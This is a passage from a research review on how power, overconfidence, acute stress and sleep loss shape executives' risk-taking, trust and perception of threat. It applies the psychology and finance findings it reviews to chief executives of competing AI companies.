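where R′(I) is the true return on the last dollar. If she overestimates returns by 25%, she continues until the last dollar brings back only 80 cents. If she is short of cash, she could sell new shares, but she thinks the market undervalues them, so she invests less than she would like. Her company's investment should therefore rise and fall with its cash flow. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern among the executives they had classed as overconfident, especially at companies that relied on issuing shares.

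These executives were also more likely to buy other companies. In separate work on mergers, the two economists found that bidders' share prices fell by an average of 0.90% in the three days around a bid when the executive had kept options too long, compared with 0.12% for other bidders. Investors seem to have expected these executives' deals to destroy more value.

Executives who kept options past the 67% threshold beat the S&P 500 share index only 46% of the time, which suggests they probably weren't waiting because they knew something good about the company that investors did not. Malmendier and Tate argue that a higher tolerance for risk doesn't explain the results either, because risk-tolerant executives would be more willing to borrow, so their investment would depend less on cash flow. In *Corporate Financial Policies With Overconfident Managers*, a study of how companies raise money,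 Malmendier, Tate and Jonathan Yan got similar results when they judged overconfidence by how the press portrayed executives.

Low ability is harder to rule out, and some of what looks like overconfidence may be generally poor judgment. Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared how long chief executives kept their options with detailed assessments of their personalities. Those who kept options too long had several traits of overconfident people, but they also tended to be less able, and less able executives showed the same link between investment and cash flow.

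The option studies also can't show that power makes people overconfident, because everyone in them was already a chief executive. The studies compare bolder and more cautious people in similar positions. Malmendier and Tate treat overconfidence as a lasting trait and accept that boards may choose people who have it. Their one hint about power is that investment followed cash flow more closely when the chief executive was also president and chairman of the board, but boards may give those titles to people who were already bold.

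### Powerful chief executives and founders

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) argues that when several executives have to agree, their mistakes partly cancel out. If four people have equal influence and make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average judgment varies only half as much as one person's. Such a group makes fewer terrible or brilliant decisions, so a company with one dominant leader should have more extreme results, good and bad, even if that leader likes risk no more than her colleagues do.

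Adams and colleagues studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful for having founded the company, being the only executive on the board, or holding all the top titles. After adjusting for company size, age, industry and other differences, they found that monthly share returns varied about 22% more over time at founder-run companies. Being the only executive on the board had a smaller and less consistent effect, and holding all the top titles had no clear effect on share returns. Power made a difference mainly in industries that give managers wide discretion.

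Founder-run companies were also more profitable. After similar adjustments, their annual return on assets was about 1.7 percentage points higher than that of other companies. The average across all the companies was 5.4%. But the sample included only companies among America's 500 largest in 1998. It left out founders whose companies had failed or stayed small, which probably makes founders look better than they are.

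Founders differ from hired executives in more than power. Bold people may be more likely to start companies, and boards may keep founders in charge of volatile businesses because founders understand those businesses best. After further tests, Adams and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with power causing the variability. But their measures of power rarely changed from year to year, so they could seldom compare the same company before and after its leader gained or lost power.

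Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founder CEOs with hired CEOs in *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (2017). Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, more often issued earnings forecasts that turned out too high, and held their stock options longer. Because these measures agree, it is unlikely that founders only talk more confidently. The study cannot show whether founding and running a company made them overconfident or whether overconfident people are more willing to found one.

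Powerful leaders can also endanger a company by hiding problems. The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* reports research that links them to a higher risk of a sudden share-price crash, and says they are more likely to withhold bad news. Such a crash may come from concealment rather than a bold strategy.

Chief executives may matter less to ordinary company performance than these studies suggest. Board Agenda (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari in which chief executives accounted for only about 2% of the variation in share returns. But that figure covers mostly routine business and does not measure how much one person matters in a rare, irreversible decision.

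### When boldness pays and when power brings caution

*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012), by David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh, found that companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices but also invested more in innovation and obtained more patents for a given research budget. The gain in innovation appeared only in innovative industries, which would include AI. A board could therefore have good reasons to choose an overconfident leader. But patents and share prices measure benefits to the company and leave out harm to everyone else. Investors can also limit their losses from one company's failure by spreading their money over many companies, but the public has no similar protection against a serious accident with a widely used AI model.

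Power can also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao found that people's sense of power explained far more of their behaviour than their actual power did. After adjusting for this sense of power, they found that people with more actual power were more inhibited. This may partly be a side effect of the adjustment, since felt and actual power are so closely related, but it fits an executive who controls thousands of jobs and still feels at the mercy of investors.

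Jon Maner and colleagues found in *Power, Risk, and the Status Quo* (2007) that having power led people who strongly wanted it to make more conservative decisions, apparently to protect their position. A chief executive with the same motive might take large risks with a product launch but very few with her control of the company.

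## Power, trust and the perception of threats

Suppose the head of an AI company offers to delay his next model by two months if the chief executive of a rival company delays hers. Her answer depends partly on whether she trusts him. Power could lower her trust in two ways. If she depends less on him than he does on her, she has less to gain by taking a chance on him. She may also suspect that anyone who is kind to a powerful person wants something in return. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly on pairs of strangers or colleagues. The political scientist Caleb Pomeroy has since asked whether leaders who feel that their country is strong see more threats abroad.

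### Depending less on other people

*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) found in experiments that people with less power trusted more than people with more power. Simple models of self-interest predict the opposite. A powerful person can easily find another partner, so he has little reason to treat any one partner well, and the weaker partner should foresee this.

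*Who you gonna trust?* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015) describes the four experiments. In the first, people negotiated the sale of mobile phones, and those with a good alternative buyer trusted their negotiating partner less. The second was a trust game in which players who could switch partners sent less money. In the last two, participants imagined being a typist who could offer a new client a free sample in the hope of further work. They were less willing to offer one when they had more power over the client.

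Schilke and his co-authors think that people who depend on someone hope he is kind, and come to believe it because the alternative is uncomfortable. According to Eller College of Management's *More Power Means Less Trust* (2015), the weaker side trusted more because it believed in the partner's benevolence, not his ability or integrity. If this explanation is right, power mainly removes a reason for wishful thinking, and a powerful person's lower trust could be the more accurate judgment.

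In *Durable power and generalized trust in everyday social exchange*, Wu and Wilkes (2016) objected that people with attractive alternatives don't need to trust their partners, so a player who can go elsewhere may send less money without thinking worse of the other player. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016) replied in *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*, maintaining that the effect extends beyond temporary positions in a laboratory.

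A much larger project has since produced different results. *Relative power and interpersonal trust* (Du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports 24 studies with 10,531 participants. One closely repeated the trust game with switchable partners. Powerful and powerless players did not differ significantly, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the original result (p = 0.27, reported in the supplement). With only about 50 people in each group, this study could have missed a moderate effect.

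The other studies mostly compared unequal pairs with equal ones, which few earlier experiments had done. Du Plessis and colleagues found that both the stronger and the weaker person in an unequal pair trusted less than equals did, because they saw more conflict between their interests. In one study, people acting as supervisors and people acting as subordinates both trusted their partner less in a trust game than people acting as peers did. The drop was not always statistically significant for the stronger partner. In one of the larger supplementary studies, the p-value was 0.08 for the stronger partner and 0.001 for the weaker one.

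In one supplementary study, powerful people trusted others' goodwill less than equals did, but were just as confident that others would behave predictably. A chief executive might therefore rely on her safety team to do its job while doubting that it has her interests at heart. Unequal power also reduced trust less when the pair's group was competing with another group. A race between companies might thus lead a chief executive to trust her own staff more, though the result doesn't show how far she would trust the rival.

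### Suspicion of kindness

Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky (2012), in *How power corrupts relationships*, argued that power weakens the trust that a favour normally builds, because a powerful person can always explain the favour by what the giver hopes to get. In three experiments, they gave people a role in a hierarchy or used words to make them think about power, then asked about favours that people remembered or imagined. Those with power more often thought that the giver had acted out of self-interest, and they felt less thankful, less inclined to return the favour and less trusting. A fourth study extended the idea to marriages, using the difference between the spouses' incomes as a proxy for power.

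Du Plessis and colleagues repeated one of these experiments twice, the second time with a larger sample and a preregistered plan. Participants thought of a colleague with less, equal or more power and imagined that colleague had done them a favour. Those who thought of a less powerful colleague trusted that colleague less than others trusted an equal (p = 0.010 and p = 0.029). But participants also trusted a more powerful colleague less than an equal, which suspicion of flatterers can't explain. When the researchers removed the favour, participants still trusted a less powerful colleague less than an equal in one study (p = 0.040), but the difference was not significant in a repeat (p = 0.19). Cynicism about favours is probably at most part of the explanation.

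However, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes research suggesting that powerful people can be more grateful, because high self-esteem lets them take a kindness as a compliment. A chief executive could be wrong to respond with either cynicism or gratitude. Some cynicism is justified because people do court those who control money and jobs, and a leader who takes every kindness at face value will be easy to flatter.

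Distrustful leaders might also have been distrustful before they had power. *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) found that cynical people want power more than others do but are no more successful at getting it. This finding counts against the idea that organisations fill their top posts with cynics, but it is less informative about founders, who don't need anyone to promote them.

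### Seeing things from another person's position

Power could also lead to misplaced distrust if it makes people worse at imagining how a situation looks to somebody else. The best-known evidence is *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006), in which 57 students recalled having or lacking power and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who recalled having power, 33% drew the E as if they were reading it themselves, so that it looked backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. In groups of that size, the difference is about six people.

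In the paper's other experiments, people with power were more likely to overlook that others didn't know what they themselves knew, and were worse at reading emotions from faces. But when Ebersole and colleagues repeated the E experiment for *Many Labs 3* (2016), with far more participants at some 20 universities, they found practically no difference between the groups. The E experiment is therefore poor evidence that years in command make a person worse at taking another's view, although the failed replication doesn't settle whether they do.

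### Pomeroy's study of states

Pomeroy (2025) argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that power makes leaders feel less safe, whereas most theories of international relations assume that it makes states safer and should therefore make their leaders feel safer. In his account, military and economic strength gives leaders a sense of power, which makes them rely more on gut feelings, mental shortcuts and existing beliefs, and less on new information about others. Intuitive judgments of foreign states tend to exaggerate danger. For example, people attribute a rival's arms purchases to evil intentions and overlook its fear of being attacked. On this view, leaders of weaker states judge others more carefully because they have to pay closer attention to them.

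This departs from the original approach-inhibition theory, in which Keltner and colleagues expected powerful people to perceive less threat. Pomeroy relies instead on later research, including nine studies by Marlon Mooijman and colleagues in which power increased distrust, and distrust made people favour punishment as a deterrent.

#### The experiments

In 2021 Pomeroy asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All were told there was a 10% chance that the neighbour would eventually use the weapons against them. Some were told that their country was much more powerful and that an attack on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of success. Others were told that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of success. On scales from 0 to 10, the group told they were much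 more powerful rated the threat 0.25 points higher and their support for an attack 0.26 points higher. Power made more difference to people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

In 2024 Pomeroy gave 1,434 Americans a similar story, in which the neighbour was only suspected of building a bomb. He added a third group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour and had a 5% chance of a successful attack. The table compares the strongest group with the weakest.

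| What people rated | Scale | Difference with high power |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour probably has aggressive intentions | 7-point | +0.24 |
| Nearby countries will soon build nuclear weapons too | 7-point | +0.15 |
| Support for attacking the nuclear sites | 10-point | +1.21 |
| Risky military action now is better than possible losses later | 7-point | +0.96 |
| The situation is urgent | 7-point | +0.37 |
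| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10-point | +0.45 |

Pomeroy treats the last three ratings as signs of intuitive thinking. In his statistical analysis, they accounted for all of power's effect on the two beliefs about threat and 77% of its effect on support for an attack. People who said they trust their hunches also scored higher on all three. In a separate experiment about a future crisis over Taiwan, Americans under time pressure were more likely to see China as a serious threat, which supports the link between hasty judgment and perceived danger.

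The main weakness is that Pomeroy changed two things at once, giving the strong countries both more power and a 90% chance of destroying the nuclear sites. Someone calculating coolly should be more willing to attack with a 90% chance of success than with a 5% chance, and should think the matter more urgent if the opportunity will soon pass. Two of the three signs of intuitive thinking could therefore be signs of calculation instead. The effects on perceived threat are less open to this objection, but they are much smaller, at about a quarter of a point.

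#### Russian elites and American documents

Pomeroy reanalysed interviews that other researchers had conducted with 245 members of the Russian elite in 2020 to see whether real decision-makers show the same pattern. The interviewees included officials, legislators and military officers, as well as people in business, the media and universities. Those who thought Russia's influence and military strength had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. A one-unit rise in Pomeroy's score for perceived Russian power was associated with roughly double the odds of calling the United States a threat. The association held after he adjusted for military service, hawkish attitudes and membership of the ruling party.

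These interviews cannot show that feeling strong caused the fear. The Russian government told its citizens both that their country had regained its strength and that the West was hostile, so people who believed official statements would have agreed with both. Adjusting for party membership removes only part of that problem. Pomeroy therefore added an experiment in which some Americans read that their country's power had risen over the past decade and others read that it had fallen. Those who read that it had risen agreed more strongly that the United States faced many security threats.

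His last source is a collection of American foreign-policy documents from 1945 to 1988, 300 volumes containing more than 142 million words. A computer model gave every word a position in a mathematical space according to the words that appeared within six words of it, so that words used in similar contexts ended up close together. Pomeroy then calculated

score = similarity of strength words to threat words − similarity of weakness words to threat words

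where the strength words included "stronger" and "capable", combined with "we", "us" and "our", and the threat words included "hostile" with the name of a rival. A score above zero means that officials wrote about threats more in the context of American strength than of American weakness. The scores were small but reliably above zero for the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. They shrank when Pomeroy held constant words such as "feel" and "instinct", which he used as signs of intuition.

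A meeting in March 1970 illustrates the pattern. President Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength", while a defence official listed ways in which Soviet missiles could endanger its cities, airfields and bombers. But officials at such meetings are there to compare their own forces with the enemy's. Military staff also write about "capabilities" constantly and rarely call themselves powerless, so strength words may appear near threat words simply because of how they write. The perceived threat may also come first and lead a government to build up its forces.

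Earlier experiments also point in different directions. Pomeroy cites one by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero in which people on the stronger side saw less military threat, and another by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks in which the military balance had no effect on support for aggression. His own evidence is broader, and its three kinds of data agree. The findings suggest that power does not reliably make leaders feel safe, but it is less certain that power makes them markedly more afraid.

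### From powerful states to rival AI companies

If Pomeroy is right, a company that builds up a large lead in the hope of feeling safe enough to slow down may be disappointed, because the lead itself could make its rivals look more dangerous. The argument that power causes excessive distrust between AI companies, or between states competing over AI, needs five premises:

1. The leaders feel that they, or their organisations, are powerful.
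2. That feeling makes people see more hostility in others.
3. The effect also occurs between competing AI companies or states.
4. It is large enough to change decisions after advisers and boards have had their say.
5. The resulting view of the rival is more hostile than the facts justify.

The first premise is plausible for a company that is ahead, though its leader may still feel dependent on investors. Pomeroy's results support the second, but Du Plessis and colleagues found that only power over a particular person affected trust, not feeling powerful in general. Two companies of similar strength have little power over each other, so the Du Plessis finding gives no reason to expect extra distrust between them.

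The third premise is stronger for states than for companies, because Pomeroy studied states. The participants in his main experiments imagined a neighbouring country that was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies hire each other's staff and may share investors. As for the fourth premise, a difference of a quarter of a point on a rating scale would rarely change a decision by itself, although Pomeroy cites work by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues showing that hawkish biases survive group discussion. Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

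The fifth premise is the hardest to defend because the threats may be real. A competitor may be planning to break an agreement, and a foreign government may be trying to steal a model's weights. A leading company also has more worth stealing than a small one, so its head should expect more attempts. Likewise, the Russians who thought Ukraine was hostile in 2020 had good reason to, because Russia had annexed Crimea six years earlier.

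Pomeroy's experiments partly meet this objection, because all participants read that the chance of attack was 10%. But a 10% chance has no correct rating on a scale from 0 to 10, so the results cannot show whether the strong overrated the danger or the weak underrated it. Pomeroy says that by "inflation" he means perceiving more threat than standard theories predict, not worse judgment. His conclusion that threats are "often a figment of power-induced imagination" goes further than that definition.

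A simple calculation shows when the bias would matter. Suppose that the chief executive gains 3 units if both companies delay their models, loses 7 if she delays and the rival secretly carries on, and gets 0 if she refuses. If p is her estimate of the chance that he will cheat, delaying is worth

3 × (1 − p) − 7 × p = 3 − 10p

so she should accept whenever p is below 30%. If the true chance is 25% and power adds ten percentage points to her estimate, she wrongly refuses. If the true chance is 60%, she should refuse anyway, and her bias changes nothing. Excessive distrust does its damage when a rival is fairly trustworthy but not obviously so, and better means of verifying the delay would help there whether or not she is biased.

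One could test the fifth premise by having leaders record how likely they think a rival is to take a hostile step, such as launching early, and later checking how often rivals did. Forecasts that were regularly too high would be evidence of excessive fear. Accurate forecasts would be harder to interpret, because a leader who expects a race and speeds up gives her rival a reason to do the same.

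## What acute stress does to one person's judgment

The people in the experiments on power were usually calm when they made their choices, unlike a chief executive who has just learned that someone has stolen her model's weights. Her body's response to the news will change over the next few hours.

### How the body responds

Within seconds of a stressful event, the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, raises the heart rate and releases adrenaline and noradrenaline. A slower chain of hormones, starting in the brain, leads the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which makes stored energy available. Cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, according to *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (Mulay, Doehring and colleagues, 2025).

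In *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*, Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016) took blood samples from 26 men over more than two hours. Those who went through a mock job interview had raised adrenaline and cortisol straight afterwards, but both had fallen back by the next measurement, about half an hour later. Cortisol can still affect the brain after its level has dropped, because it also changes which genes are active in brain cells, and these effects start late and last for hours (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016, *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*).

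If news of the theft arrives at 9:00, a decision at 9:05 comes during the rush of adrenaline and one at 9:30 comes near the cortisol peak. By 11:30 the hormones may be back to normal while some of their effects continue. Most experiments use a single stressor that ends within half an hour, but in a real crisis each new piece of bad news can restart the response.

People also respond very differently to the same event. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014), 55 people went through a group version of the mock interview, and only 26 had a clear rise in cortisol.

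### Memory, flexibility and self-control

Shields and his co-authors combined 51 experiments on a total of 2,486 people to find out how acute stress affects the basic abilities behind planning and reasoning. They measured effects with g, which is almost the same as d. A negative g means stressed people did worse.

| Ability | What a typical test requires | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Remembering a sequence of letters while new ones keep arriving | −0.20 |
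| Cognitive flexibility | Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 |
| Ignoring distractions | Attending only to the relevant information | −0.21 |
| Stopping an action | Holding back a practised response on a signal | +0.30 |

The losses are small on average but larger on harder tasks. Stress hardly affected working memory when people had little to remember (effect size −0.05) and impaired it more when they had a lot (−0.30). For demanding tasks in the most carefully controlled experiments, Shields and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.52. Weighing test results, legal advice and a rival's plans in one meeting is closer to the demanding tasks.

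The results for flexibility and self-control are less certain. Only six experiments, with 280 people, tested flexibility, and *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* later reported a brief improvement instead. The improvement in people's ability to stop an action was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Dang (2017), in a commentary with the same title as the meta-analysis, argued that the meta-analysis had put several tests of self-control in the wrong categories. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the categories as based on earlier research.

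Cortisol alone can't explain these losses. Even a fairly small dose of cortisol, given as a drug, raises levels of the hormone four or five times as much as stress does, yet across the drug experiments it did not impair these abilities overall. Stress also harmed working memory more when the test came longer after the stressor, while the drug's effect changed from harmful to helpful with time. Shields and his co-authors suggest that inflammatory molecules, which peak later than cortisol, may be partly responsible. An executive who feels better an hour after bad news may therefore still be worse than usual at keeping several facts in mind.

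Stress can also make people decide before they have considered all their options. For *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer that tracked which answers they had looked at. Students threatened with electric shocks more often answered before looking at every option, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. Students who searched in a more orderly way tended to get more answers right.

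Keinan set no time limit, so time pressure can't explain the result. It also made no difference whether the students had some control over the threat. If executives react the same way, giving a frightened executive more time may not be enough to make her read every option on her list.

### Does stress make people take more risks?

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 experiments on 1,829 people in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016) and found that stressed people sought more reward and took more risks. However, Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues found in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) that stress increased risk-taking in tasks where taking risks loses money on average (d = 0.26), but had almost no effect in other tasks (d = 0.01).

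One common task of the first kind is a dice game. Betting on a single number wins a lot if it comes up but loses money over time, while betting on several numbers at once wins less but more often. Stress may make people worse at working out which bets are bad, rather than simply giving them a taste for risk. A taste for risk should also make them gamble more when gambling costs them nothing on average, and stressed people don't.

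According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, Starcke and Brand considered whether stress draws people towards large, immediate rewards and away from thoughts of loss, or makes them choose haphazardly without weighing all the options. Keinan's findings fit the second explanation.

Individual experiments disagree much more than these averages suggest. *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) lists 16 earlier studies that used similar methods. Five found no significant effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some people or conditions, three found more caution, and three found both. Half of the studies had fewer than 80 participants. An experiment needs about 460 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, and none of the 16 studies was that large.

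#### Mistakes that look like a change in attitude

Most of these studies counted how often people chose the risky option, which can mislead when stress causes mistakes. Suppose someone would choose the safe option in 3 of 10 decisions when calm. If stress makes her pick the wrong option one time in five, she will choose the safe one 3.8 times on average (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2) and look more cautious. If she would have chosen the safe option 7 times when calm, the same error rate lowers that to 6.2 and she looks bolder. Her attitude to risk hasn't changed in either case. In the dice game, good players nearly always bet safely, so almost any mistake makes them look more willing to take risks.

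Parslow and Rose designed their experiment to detect such mistakes. They gave 194 people lists of choices between two coin tosses. The second toss became steadily more attractive down each list, so anyone who switched to it and then back again had made an error. Thirty-five minutes after the start of a group mock interview, stressed people were no more or less willing to take risks than the others. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.47, so it could have missed a small effect, but a further statistical analysis favoured no effect over an effect.

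Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, went further and measured attitudes and mistakes separately. On each of two days, 120 people held an arm in either ice water or lukewarm water for three minutes, then made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. The model that the researchers fitted to these choices gives a gamble that wins G dollars or loses L dollars the value

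value = ½ × G^ρ − ½ × λ × L^ρ

The number ρ measures a person's attitude to risk. When it is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, so the person prefers a sure gain to a gamble worth the same on average. The number λ measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. A third number measures consistency, or how reliably the person chooses the option they value more.

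Stress changed none of the three. The average ρ was 0.92 with or without stress, and λ was 2.19 with stress and 2.22 without. With those figures, a typical participant would risk $10 on a coin toss only for a possible win of at least about $23.40 when stressed, or $23.80 when calm. Coming back for the second day had a larger effect than the ice water, raising the required win to about $28.

The finding on consistency is evidence against the idea that stress causes mistakes in every kind of decision. But people were making simple choices that they had practised, with clearly stated odds. Mistakes are more likely when people have to learn the odds or compare many options, as in several of the tasks Starcke and Brand included.

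In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked 57 male students to bet on whether a coin was behind a red or a blue square. The odds in favour of the more common colour ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. A sensible player bets more as the odds improve. Men who had just been stressed with ice water and singing in front of an observer adjusted their bets to the odds less than the others did. For a leader, this could be worse than general boldness, because she would be too cautious about good plans and too willing to go ahead with poor ones.

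#### Timing and the people tested

The brain-imaging experiment by Mulay and colleagues tested people in the first minutes of stress. Forty adults did sums in a scanner with time limits that were always shorter than their own average, while a bar on the screen showed how badly they were doing. They then made 84 choices between a sure payment and a gamble worth the same on average. They gambled 37.1% of the time, compared with 40.9% after easier sums, a difference of about three choices.

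After stress, the scans showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, although Mulay and colleagues had expected an increase. They point out that the sure payment was also the option that took less thought. If that is why people chose it, stress could make people cautious in one task and reckless in another, depending on which option takes less thought.

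Buckert and colleagues tested people later, near the cortisol peak, and never told them whether they had won, so learning during the task could not explain any effect. Overall, the stressed group took no more risks than the controls. But the 26 people whose cortisol clearly rose chose the gamble over a sure gain 54% of the time, compared with 41% for the controls. When the experimenters hid some or all of the odds, which economists call ambiguity, stress made no difference. Stressed and unstressed people alike chose the gamble with hidden odds about half the time. This matters for AI companies because nobody knows the true odds that a new model will cause serious harm.

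In *Stress and decision making*, a 2013 experiment by Stephan Pabst and colleagues, people played the dice game at different times after the stress began. Buckert and colleagues report that the players chose more safely after 5 and 18 minutes and more riskily after 28. Yamakawa and colleagues tested people two hours after the mock interview and found that they made fewer risky choices between possible gains, but only when the gamble and the sure option had the same average payoff.

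| Study | Minutes from the start of stress to the decisions | Effect on risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Mulay and colleagues | About 5–10 | Slightly less |
| Pabst and colleagues | 5 and 18 | Less |
| Pabst and colleagues | 28 | More |
| Sokol-Hessner and colleagues | About 15–40 | None |
| Buckert and colleagues | About 30–45 | More for gains, if cortisol rose |
| Parslow and Rose | 35 | None |
| Yamakawa and colleagues | More than 120 | Less for some gains |

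Timing may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has yet shown that it explains most of it. Adrenaline might make people cautious before cortisol makes them bold, and these opposite effects might have cancelled out in Sokol-Hessner's experiment because its task covered both periods. But people whose cortisol rose more did not choose differently in that experiment, and Parslow and Rose found no effect near the peak. Pabst's and Yamakawa's experiments were also small, with only 40 and 26 participants.

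Findings on how people differ under stress also conflict. In Buckert's experiment, people with a large cortisol response took more risks. Dreyer and colleagues found the reverse among 80 students playing a card game in which the tempting decks lose money over time. Students with a large response chose more safely than those with a small one. They had to learn which decks were bad from their wins and losses, so a stronger response may have helped them learn. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a strong response, and those who have one may differ in other ways. Several studies found that stress made men bolder and women more cautious, but others found no such difference. In Starcke and Brand's analysis, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051 for social stressors).

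The two experiments that best separated attitudes toward risk from mistakes in judging it found no change in attitudes, so a brief scare probably doesn't make most people much more willing to take risks. There is more reason to worry that stressed people will misjudge complicated risks, particularly if they look at only some of the options.

### Impatience and longer periods of stress

An executive under pressure might also give too much weight to immediate benefits, such as ending a crisis today by promising an early launch. Psychologists measure this kind of impatience by offering people a choice between a small sum now and a larger one later. They often describe the choices with the formula

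present value = A ÷ (1 + k × D)

where A is the later sum, D the delay and k the person's impatience. Someone who is undecided between €20 now and €40 in a month has a k of 1 per month. To that person, €40 in three months is worth only €10 today.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 11 experiments with 1,097 people. Stressed people were slightly more impatient on average, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 more impatient to 0.20 less. Without one extreme experiment, the estimate fell to 0.03, with a range from 0.17 more impatient to 0.11 less. An earlier meta-analysis had found a moderate to large effect, but most of its studies used questionnaires about stress in people's lives. People with less money or education may be both more stressed and less able to wait, so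 such studies can't show that stress causes impatience.

Forbes and colleagues left out tasks in which people have to discover the long-term consequences of their choices for themselves, though these tasks are closer to running a company. Yang's students also played such a game, in which they chose between two machines for making oxygen on Mars. Machine B always produced 500 units more than machine A on the current turn, but each use of A raised the output of both machines over the next ten turns. Someone who always used A would end up with 1,400 units a turn, compared with 900 for someone who always used B. The players weren't told this, and the stressed men chose A less often. However, Forbes and colleagues cite another learning experiment in which stressed people were better at securing long-term rewards.

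Stress that lasts for days may have different effects. In *Cortisol Shifts Financial Risk Preferences* (2014), Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues gave volunteers cortisol for eight days, to imitate the rise they had earlier measured in financial traders when markets were volatile. By the end, the volunteers had become more averse to risk. This placebo-controlled experiment is good evidence about cortisol but weaker evidence about a long crisis, which also involves real threats, long hours and lost sleep. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues mention another study that estimated cortisol over two months from hair samples and found no link with risk attitudes, although people with more cortisol were less averse to losses.

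### Taking in bad news

Stress could also improve judgment in at least one way. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Neil Garrett and colleagues asked people to estimate their chance of suffering various misfortunes, such as a burglary, then showed them the average risk and asked for a new estimate. People usually change their estimate more when the news is good (the risk is lower than they thought) than when it is bad. This bias disappeared among people who had just learned that they would have to give a speech in front of judges, because they took more account of the bad news.

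The researchers saw the same pattern in firefighters on duty. Those who were more anxious took in bad news better. Their anxiety varied naturally, so something else could have caused the pattern in the firefighters, but the laboratory experiment had a comparison group that expected no speech. Other psychologists have argued that this way of measuring optimism can make people appear biased through arithmetic alone. That criticism casts doubt on how biased people normally are, but does not easily explain why a threat would change the result.

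A frightening event might therefore make a chief executive more willing to believe her safety team's warnings. This could offset some of the optimism about risks that Anderson and Galinsky found in people who felt powerful, though Garrett and colleagues did not vary their participants' power. Those participants also received a plain number about a personal risk, which is much easier to accept than a colleague's argument that one's own plan has caused the danger. Even if the leader believed a warning, she would still have to find a better plan while stress made it harder to keep the facts in mind and compare alternatives.

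### Sleep loss

A crisis that runs through the night adds sleep loss to stress. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne tested how sleep loss affects planning in *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999). Ten people played a marketing game twice, once during 36 hours without sleep and once with normal sleep. The game required them to revise their plans as new information came in. After 32 to 36 hours awake, they stuck with decisions that no longer worked, and their performance collapsed. But they did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning about written passages. An exhausted executive might therefore understand a report well and still fail to change a plan in response.

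Ten people is a small sample, but a later experiment had a similar result. For *Feedback Blunting* (2015), Paul Whitney and colleagues kept 13 people awake for 62 hours while another 13 slept normally. Everyone learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to, and then the researchers reversed the rule without warning. The rested people mostly adapted, but the sleep-deprived people had great difficulty.

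The evidence on risk-taking is less consistent. In *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues found that after one night without sleep, people cared more about increasing their gains and less about limiting their losses. In *Insufficient Sleep* (2017), Angelina Maric and colleagues found no increase in risk-taking among young men after a single sleepless night. But after sleeping about five hours a night for a week, the same men took more financial risks than after normal sleep and did not notice the change.

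## Stress, trust and dissent in groups

In a crisis, a chief executive has to decide whom to believe while the people around her decide how much to tell her. Psychologists have studied the effect of stress on trust mostly in pairs of strangers, and its effect on dissent mostly in groups with a leader.

### Trust between strangers

Two small experiments on how stress affects trust had opposite results. In *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (2012), von Dawans, Heinrichs and colleagues put 34 male students through a group version of the mock interview, while 33 others did similar tasks without a panel judging them. All of them then played games for money with strangers who had been through neither procedure. In one version of the trust game, a player who didn't trust his partner got 14 points. A player who did got 30 if the partner shared and nothing if the partner kept everything,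 so trusting earned more on average only if the chance of sharing was above 47%.

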